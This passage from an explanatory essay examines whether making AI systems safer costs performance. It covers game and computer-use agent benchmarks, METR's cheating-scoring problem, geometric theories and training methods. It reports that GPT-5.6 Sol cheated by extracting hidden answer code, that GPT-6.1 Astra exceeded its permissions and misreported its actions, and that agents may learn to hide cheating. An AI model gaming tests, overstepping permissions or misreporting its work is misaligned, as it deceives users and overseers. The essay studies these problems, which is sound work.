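With multipliers alone, the robots got almost no reward and still slightly exceeded the cost limit. Gradient shaping greatly raised reward and lowered cost on both tasks, so the training method caused nearly all of the apparent trade-off between safety and reward. A trade-off may remain on the first task, where CRPO got slightly more reward than gradient shaping but far exceeded the cost limit. On the second task, CRPO did slightly better than gradient shaping on both reward and cost.

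In some tasks, safety and performance do not conflict, because the reward already subtracts the harm. In the standard CliffWalking task, an agent crosses a small grid, losing 1 point per step and 100 for falling off a cliff. In *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), the agent could return to its previous position after a move that looked much worse than expected. Falls dropped by over 99.8% and the average score rose by 55%. Few real robots can undo a fall, though, and the result could have been different if the score had not penalized falling.

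### Text games with labels for harm

MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023) tests a broader range of harm in 134 text adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the agent chooses from a list of actions, which are labeled for harms such as deception, killing and stealing. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) gives an example in which an enemy holds the player at gunpoint and an agent trained only on reward learns to shoot, because killing the enemy is one of the game's goals.

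Pan and colleagues also trained agents with an *artificial conscience*, a language model that scores each action for harm. If the score passes a threshold, training subtracts a penalty from the action's expected value. An action worth 8 points with a penalty of 5 is then worth 3, and ranks below a harmless one worth 6. According to Swoboda and Lauwaert, the conscience reduced ten kinds of harm in the original experiments but made deception, betrayal and trespassing more common. They suggest that its training data did not clearly label acts such as white lies as wrong. Telling GPT-4 to behave ethically reduced every kind of harm except deception, which rose slightly.

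In November 2025, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, published new results on ten of the games. They tried to make a reward-trained agent less harmful without retraining it, by blending its choices with those of classifiers that recognise harmful actions:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{RL}(a) + \alpha\,P_{attribute}(a)$$

$P_{RL}$ is the agent's probability of choosing action $a$, $P_{attribute}$ is the classifiers' probability, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the classifiers. Points in the table are a percentage of those available. The other scores are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100, and lower is better. "Power" covers gaining money, influence and the like.

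| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on reward | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Reward-trained, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifiers only, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

No agent beat the reward-trained one on both points and violations. Mujtaba and colleagues call the trade-off "necessary", but its size depended heavily on the method. The conscience removed over 90% of the violations that the reward-trained agent committed beyond the random-play level, and lowered that agent's score of 29.7 points by only 2. Blending at $\alpha = 0.5$ removed slightly more violations but lowered the score by 14 points.

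The formula may explain why blending lowers scores so much. Suppose a scene offers three harmless actions and the trained agent chooses the best one 90% of the time. The classifiers don't distinguish between the three, so they give each a probability of a third. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the blended agent picks the best action only 62% of the time, and loses points even though no action was harmful. The conscience, by contrast, changes the value only of actions it classifies as harmful.

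Blending did better on individual kinds of harm. With $\alpha = 1$, its score for killing was 50, compared with 102 for the conscience. But agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Measuring only killing would therefore overestimate the gain in safety.

These scores count violations over a whole game, so an agent that survives longer has more chances to commit them. The language model in the table was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which played little better than chance. The result is therefore no evidence of how today's models would handle the same conflict.

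Part of the conflict is inherent in the games. Swoboda and Lauwaert mention an achievement that requires the player to be very cruel to a child, so no training method can produce an agent that earns it without cruelty. Other achievements reward something harmless, such as solving a mystery, but may require trespassing along the way. An agent can avoid harm without losing points only where the game offers a harmless route to them.

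### Agents that use a computer

Computer-use agents look at a screen and control the mouse and keyboard. In September 2026, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested whether training examples could teach one to take the harmless route when there is one. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on three kinds of example:

- 2,199 showed an ordinary task done successfully.
- 460 showed an agent recognising a hazard, such as a misleading pop-up, and finishing the task without triggering it.
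- 81 showed an agent refusing because the request was harmful or the task could not be done safely.

A program made the second kind by adding a hazard to an ordinary task without changing the user's goal or the test for success. It checked for harm after every step, so it could detect when an agent triggered the hazard and then undid the damage.

OSWorld measures success on 361 ordinary computer tasks. OS-BLIND has 300 tasks in which a harmless instruction can lead to harm because of what the agent finds on the computer. Its score is the share of runs in which that harm did not happen. Training ran for the same number of steps on each of the five fine-tuning mixtures below.

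| Training | OSWorld success | Harm avoided, OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Adding examples of hazards to ordinary tasks improved both task success and harm avoidance. Success rose by only about 15 tasks, which could easily be chance, but there is no sign that this kind of safety training reduced ability. The full mixture was ten times as good at avoiding harm as training on tasks alone, at about the same success rate. Its success rate was 3.5 points lower than that of the mixture without refusals. Later reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks more than made up this difference and lowered harm avoidance by only 2 points. Kang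 and colleagues did not give the mixture without refusals the same extra training, so they may only have shown that more training helps.

Most of the gain in avoidance came from the 81 refusals, which made up 3% of the examples. This matters because, as Kang and colleagues warn, OS-BLIND doesn't distinguish an agent that finished safely from one that refused or failed. An agent that did nothing would score 100%. Since the instructions in OS-BLIND are harmless, an agent also gets credit for refusing when a safe route was available. When extra refusals replaced the hazard examples, avoidance was about the same as with the full mixture, but success on OSWorld was 6.5 points lower.

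Kang and colleagues combine the scores for task completion and harm avoidance in a harmonic mean. Their final model scored 58.8, higher than every other agent they tested, though they note that the mean does not guarantee safety in use. The mean also obscures the trade-off between the two scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed more tasks than the final model (62.9%) but avoided harm less often (27.0%), so neither is better on both. Qwen3.7-Plus, which produced the successful examples for the training data, completed 73.3% of the tasks but avoided harm only 5.0% of the time, so an agent can evidently be good at computer tasks without learning to avoid hazards.

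### Does cheating count as success?

In the evaluations discussed so far, the performance score counted every success, however the agent achieved it, and a second score recorded the harm. If an agent can succeed by breaking a rule, the performance score depends on how the evaluator judges rule-breaking.

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. After its developer trains it not to cheat, it solves 5 of those 20 honestly and fails the other 15.

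| Cheating counts as | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Neither (left out) | 62.5% | 55% | −7.5 points |
| Success | 70% | 55% | −15 points |

The same training has a negative alignment tax under the first rule and a large positive one under the third.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

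| Cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Neither (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its tasks do not reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours, and excluding the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a user who wants working software. But this may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

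METR thinks the amount of cheating also depends on the prompts and on how the task instructions are worded. METR would not necessarily be reassured if a later model appeared to cheat much less, because the model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The same choice arises in training, where Cho and colleagues' covariance is likely to be negative if cheating earns reward. Better tests would reduce the conflict by preventing some cheats from earning reward.

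### GPT-6.1 Astra

Correcting the score does not always fix the problem. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI gave no new release date at the time, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

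Though it raised safety concerns, GPT-6.1 Astra completed demanding tasks from start to finish more successfully than earlier OpenAI models, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model showed less "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and described the problem as keeping a model within its limits without making it lazy when it meets an obstacle.

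This is weak evidence that the trade-off applies to every model. The press reports contain no test scores, and two successive models from one company may differ in many ways besides persistence. OpenAI did, however, give up a more capable product, at least for a time, to hold to a safety standard.

Persistence conflicts with staying within bounds only at some obstacles. If a program crashes, an agent can restart it without exceeding anyone's permission. If a file is locked because the user has no right to open it, working around the lock is a violation. An agent that treats both obstacles alike will either give up too easily or act unsafely. Training on examples of both might teach it the difference, as contrast data did for refusals. But if the locked file is the only way to finish the job, an agent that stays within its authority has to stop and ask, and if the answer is no, the task stays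 unfinished.

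## Two general accounts, from geometry inside models and correlations across them

Each of these cases used its own data, training method and tests, so a developer cannot use any of them to predict how much the next safety measure will reduce performance. Researchers have tried two more general approaches. A theory of how models represent safety and ability might make such predictions possible, and a comparison of many models might help if their safety and capability scores moved together in some regular way.

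### Safety and capability as directions

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, the model's internal representation. Shifting these numbers in certain directions changes the model's behaviour. Researchers have found, for example, a direction that makes a model more likely to refuse. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that safety is one such direction, $v$, and that a capability such as mathematics is another, $c$. For mathematics, $c$ is the direction in which a small shift raises the mathematics score fastest. Young relates how much capability is lost by making a model safer to the angle $\alpha$ between $v$ and $c$, whereas Chen, Shen and colleagues had related it to the overlap between two datasets.

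Safety training shifts the representation by some amount $\delta$. A KL penalty keeps the shift small, which Young simplifies to a budget: the length of $\delta$ can be at most $B$. If $v$ and $c$ have length 1, the safety gain is $\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta$ and the change in capability is $\Delta_C = c \cdot \delta$. The frontier follows in three steps:

1. Split the safety direction into a part along $c$ and a part along a direction $u$ at right angles to it, so that $v = \cos\alpha\; c + \sin\alpha\; u$.
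2. Split the shift in the same way, so that $\delta = \Delta_C\, c + t\, u$. Movement in any other direction would use up the budget without changing either score.
3. The safety gain is then $\Delta_C \cos\alpha + t \sin\alpha$. By Pythagoras, $\Delta_C^2 + t^2$ can be at most $B^2$, so the largest possible $t$ is $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$.

The largest safety gain for a given change in capability is therefore

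$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

The table applies this formula with a budget of 1.

| Angle | Largest safety gain | Its effect on capability | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Largest equal gain in both | $\cos^2\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
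| 120° | 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The largest possible safety gain is the same at every angle, but the angle determines how achieving it affects capability. At 60 degrees, safety training also makes the model more capable. At 120 degrees, it makes the model less capable, but a different shift achieves 87% of the safety gain with no loss of capability, and another improves both by 0.5. Improving both is impossible only at 180 degrees.

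That conclusion is too optimistic for a model that is already as good at mathematics as it can get. No small shift raises such a model's score, so the direction $c$ does not exist and the formula does not apply.

Young defines the *alignment tax rate* as $\tau = \cos^2\alpha$, the last column of the table. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is 0.25 both at 60 degrees, where improving safety also improves capability, and at 120 degrees, where improving safety reduces capability. At 0 degrees the rate is 1, and Young calls the trade-off there "linear and unavoidable". But at that angle the formula reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so the two rise together. The unavoidable conflict is at 180 degrees. Young may sometimes be thinking of $v$ as a measure of dangerous content, which safety training would have to reduce along with any capability in the same direction. In the definition of the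 frontier, however, movement along $v$ is a gain in safety.

The squared cosine correctly gives the safety gain available with capability held fixed, which is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. But a developer needs the signed cosine to predict whether a capability will rise or fall.

Young also claims that protecting a capability can make two safety goals easier to reach together if training toward one goal raises the capability and training toward the other lowers it. Suppose harmlessness and helpfulness are at right angles, and their cosines with a reasoning direction are 0.6 and −0.6. With a budget of 1, training can improve both goals by 0.71 each. Holding reasoning fixed removes the part of each goal that lies along the reasoning direction. The remaining parts are only about 56 degrees apart, but each has 0.8 of its original length, and the largest equal gain is still 0.71. Young measures gains relative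 to these shortened directions, so the improvement is only in the units. As in the argument from constraints, a restriction cannot improve on the best unrestricted result, though in this example it does not reduce that result.

### What happens as models get wider

A network probably represents far more concepts than it has numbers in its internal representation, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Unrelated concepts therefore overlap slightly by accident. In a representation with $d$ numbers, two random directions have a squared cosine of $1/d$ on average, so these accidental overlaps shrink as models get wider.

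Young uses this to split the tax rate into two parts. For several capabilities whose directions are nearly at right angles to each other, the rate is roughly the sum of their squared cosines with safety. On average,

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

where $\tau_0$ comes from capabilities that really do share something with safety, and $m'$ is the number of unrelated ones. If $\tau_0$ is 0.25 and there are 40 unrelated capabilities, the rate is 0.29 at a width of 1,000 and 0.26 at a width of 4,000, and it never falls below 0.25. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the width, even the accidental part stays the same.

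Young's examples of a lasting overlap include persuasive writing and advanced chemistry. Persuasive and manipulative writing both require understanding what the reader believes and which arguments will move them. In advanced chemistry, much of the same knowledge serves harmless and dangerous purposes.

Young calls $\tau_0$ irreducible but defines it by the structure of the data, so it is irreducible only for a given dataset. Different training examples might change it, much as contrast data changed how well models distinguished harmful requests from similar but harmless ones. So even if the rate stopped falling, that would not prove that the trade-off is inherent.

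The paper proposes measuring each task's rate in models of the same family but different widths. If the rate falls with width, the overlap is accidental and larger models should suffer less from it. If the rate levels off, Young concludes that the developer would have to change the training objective. The rate's lack of a sign is a problem here too, because a rate that levels off at 0.25 could belong to a task that safety training *improves*. Width would also be hard to isolate, since larger models in a family usually have more layers and may have seen more data. The evidence on size is mixed. RLHF hurt the performance of Anthropic's larger models less than that of its small ones, but among the InstructGPT models, the largest lost the most.

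The theory makes several other simplifying assumptions. It covers only small shifts, because a large one may change the safety and capability directions themselves. It describes the average input, so it gives no guarantee against an adversary who looks for the worst input. It also takes the safety direction as given, although finding one that captures what we mean by safety may be harder than moving a model along it.

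Young ran no new experiments but lists five earlier findings that fit the theory, including the good results from averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. Young concedes that any theory with an adjustable setting between full conflict and full independence would fit these findings equally well. The prediction about width is more useful because measurements could contradict it.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

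Some methods for protecting safety rely on a stronger assumption than Young's, namely that certain directions affect safety and little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. As in SafeLoRA, they started from the change alignment had made to a model's weights, then picked out the main directions of that change.

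They then fine-tuned aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful questions and answers, and kept only the part of the resulting change that lay along the main alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should have carried over much of the harmful learning and little of the mathematics. Instead, the alignment directions carried over more of both than random directions did. The researchers conclude that these are simply directions along which any training has a large effect.

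The results for Llama-2 7B fit this conclusion less well. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept half of the directions, mathematics accuracy rose from 20% to 26%, barely more than the 25% with random directions. Harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.74 to 2.61, compared with about 2.1 with random directions. In this model, the alignment directions affected harmfulness much more than mathematics accuracy, though they affected both.

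Other experiments by the same group support the idea that safety and ability are entangled. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data, removing the alignment directions from the resulting weight change lowered both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. In the aligned models, the weight changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training, not with those from alignment. The internal activations for two sets of harmful prompts were not always more alike than those for harmful prompts and mathematics problems.

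This doesn't refute Young's geometry, which allows any angle between safety and capability, but it casts doubt on the plan to measure the angle once, before training, and rely on it afterwards. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusals in one model, but they doubt that any such direction affects only safety and stays the same when the weights change. Their measure of overlap squares the cosines, which removes their sign, so it can't show whether learning mathematics raises or lowers safety.

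### Training only where ordinary tasks are unaffected

If a developer could find the directions that ordinary tasks use, safety training could avoid them. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a training method on this idea. They ran a model on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, and recorded the inputs that reached each weight matrix $W$. If $K$ stands for those inputs, the matrix's output is $WK$. Now suppose safety training changes the weights by $\Delta$, with $\Delta K = 0$. Then

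$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

and the output for those examples stays exactly as it was. Changes that satisfy this condition are in the *null space* of $K$. If ordinary inputs only ever used the first of two numbers, for instance, the method would reduce a gradient of $(3, 2)$ to $(0, 2)$. Real inputs use every direction to some degree, so Niu and colleagues treat directions with very little use as free.

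In Young's terms, the null-space method holds capability fixed and takes whatever safety gain is still possible. It is stricter than the correction in SAVeR², which removes part of the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with reasoning. The null-space method would also discard a change that improved ordinary tasks.

Niu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models on about 11,000 safety examples and no general tasks. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers to ordinary instructions beat reference answers.

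| Test | Llama-3-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench | 13.4% | 13.4% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, AlpacaEval | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

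Safety improved a great deal with almost no loss of performance on these tests. Llama lost the most, about 3 points on ordinary instructions. The losses in mathematics and coding, which Young describes as the exceptions, were under a point. The results don't test whether angles predict losses, because nobody measured the angles in these models beforehand.

Without the constraint, the same reinforcement learning made the models safe but clearly less able. An ordinary KL penalty protected their ability but left them considerably less safe. The new method still had a smaller trade-off. When Niu and colleagues recorded more general examples, fewer directions counted as free, so the model kept more of its ability and became less safe. A mixture of all three kinds of example protected ability better than any one kind, which suggests that skills missing from the sample get less protection.

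On Llama, a rival method trained on both safety and helpfulness data did better on ordinary instructions (97.2%) and school mathematics (78.3%) but still gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the HarmBench requests. None of the 14 tests measures whether the models began to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, which is where a loss of performance would be most likely to appear.

Ponkshe and colleagues expected methods of this general kind to reduce harm only with a comparable loss of usefulness. The null-space results suggest that this expectation is too pessimistic, at least during safety training. However, Ponkshe and colleagues chose their directions based on the changes that alignment had made, whereas Niu and colleagues chose directions that ordinary tasks leave unused.

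### Safety scores that rise with capability

One can also look for a general pattern by comparing finished models, without examining how they work inside. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* to find out whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They feared that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

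They scored 26 chat models on twelve capability tests and combined the results into one number per model, using the weighting that best separates the models. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated the rank correlation between this number and each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if both measures rank the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are reversed. Positive figures in the table mean that more capable models tended to be safer by that benchmark.

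| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers doctoral-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
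| HarmBench with an automated attack | Resists the attack | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Commits few ethical violations in text games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks rose strongly with capability. With only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 40% in either direction could easily be due to chance, so the three middle rows show no clear relationship.

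GPQA appears here as a safety benchmark because its creators meant it for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Huang and colleagues used the same questions to measure how much safety training reduces a model's reasoning ability. A developer could therefore report the same improvement on GPQA as a gain in either safety or performance.

At the other end, a model that knows more biology will usually know more of the hazardous biology in WMDP. The negative figure for sycophancy is more surprising, because the definition doesn't require a capable model to agree with its users.

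Even a small change in how researchers score a property can determine whether it rises with capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right. One popular measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score also includes a term that is small whenever the model is nearly always right.

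Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, so its score is just the second term, $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Another model is right 95% of the time and always reports 85% confidence. Its calibration error adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the second term adds $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, for a total of about 0.06. Lower is better, so the second model scores far better despite its calibration error.

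These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, and may not hold for later ones. For example, if the companies with the most capable models also did the most to make them resist attacks, a negative correlation could turn positive without any change in the benchmark. Ren and colleagues recommended checking the correlations again as developers adopt new training methods.

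### Reliability in over 500 image models

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, compared more than 500 image classifiers on three practical tasks: identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and detecting breast cancer in tissue samples. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on five properties:

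- accuracy on images like those in its training data
- how much of that accuracy it keeps when conditions change, as with a new camera or hospital
- how much it keeps against an adversary
- calibration
- how well it detects images that have nothing to do with its task

Fine-tuning large pretrained models improved three of these at once: robustness to changed conditions, calibration and the detection of irrelevant images. The best fine-tuned model's overall score, averaged over the three tasks, was about 0.08 higher than the best ordinary model's. Combining the outputs of several models raised the score by 0.12. *Plex* (2022) reports similarly broad improvements from extending large pretrained models for images and language.

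Resistance to adversarial attacks was the exception. Only adversarial training consistently improved it, and that training slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. Pretraining on a lot of data can therefore make a classifier more reliable in several ways but still leave it vulnerable to deliberate attack.

Corso and colleagues also looked for trade-offs between the five properties. They sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average, so that differences between methods would not create correlations. For most pairs of properties, one explained less than 20% of the variation in the other, which still allows a moderate correlation of up to about 0.45. But models with similar accuracy varied widely in the other properties, so a developer who measures those properties can often choose a more reliable model without losing accuracy.

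### Why a correlation across models is not the cost of safety

Safety and capability can be positively correlated across models even if making any one model safer reduces its capability. In a hypothetical example, a company applies the same safety training to three models of different sizes.

| Model | Capability, before | After | Safety, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 46 | 60 | 70 |
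| Medium | 65 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Large | 80 | 74 | 80 | 90 |

The larger models are both safer and more capable, so the rank correlation is 100% both before and after the safety training, even though the training made every model less capable. In Young's terms, safety and capability could be 120 degrees apart inside each model while both scores rise from smaller models to larger ones. Larger models are typically trained with more data and computation, which can improve both scores regardless of the safety training's effect.

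Subtracting group averages, as Corso and colleagues did, removes some of these differences but not those between models in the same group. Ren and colleagues mention holding the model constant as a sensible norm for evaluating safety methods, but warn that later researchers tend to drop such norms.

A negative correlation between safety and capability doesn't show that making a model safer worsens its performance either. More capable models contained more knowledge of hazardous biology in 2024, but O'Brien and colleagues kept much of that knowledge out of their models with almost no drop in scores on general tests.
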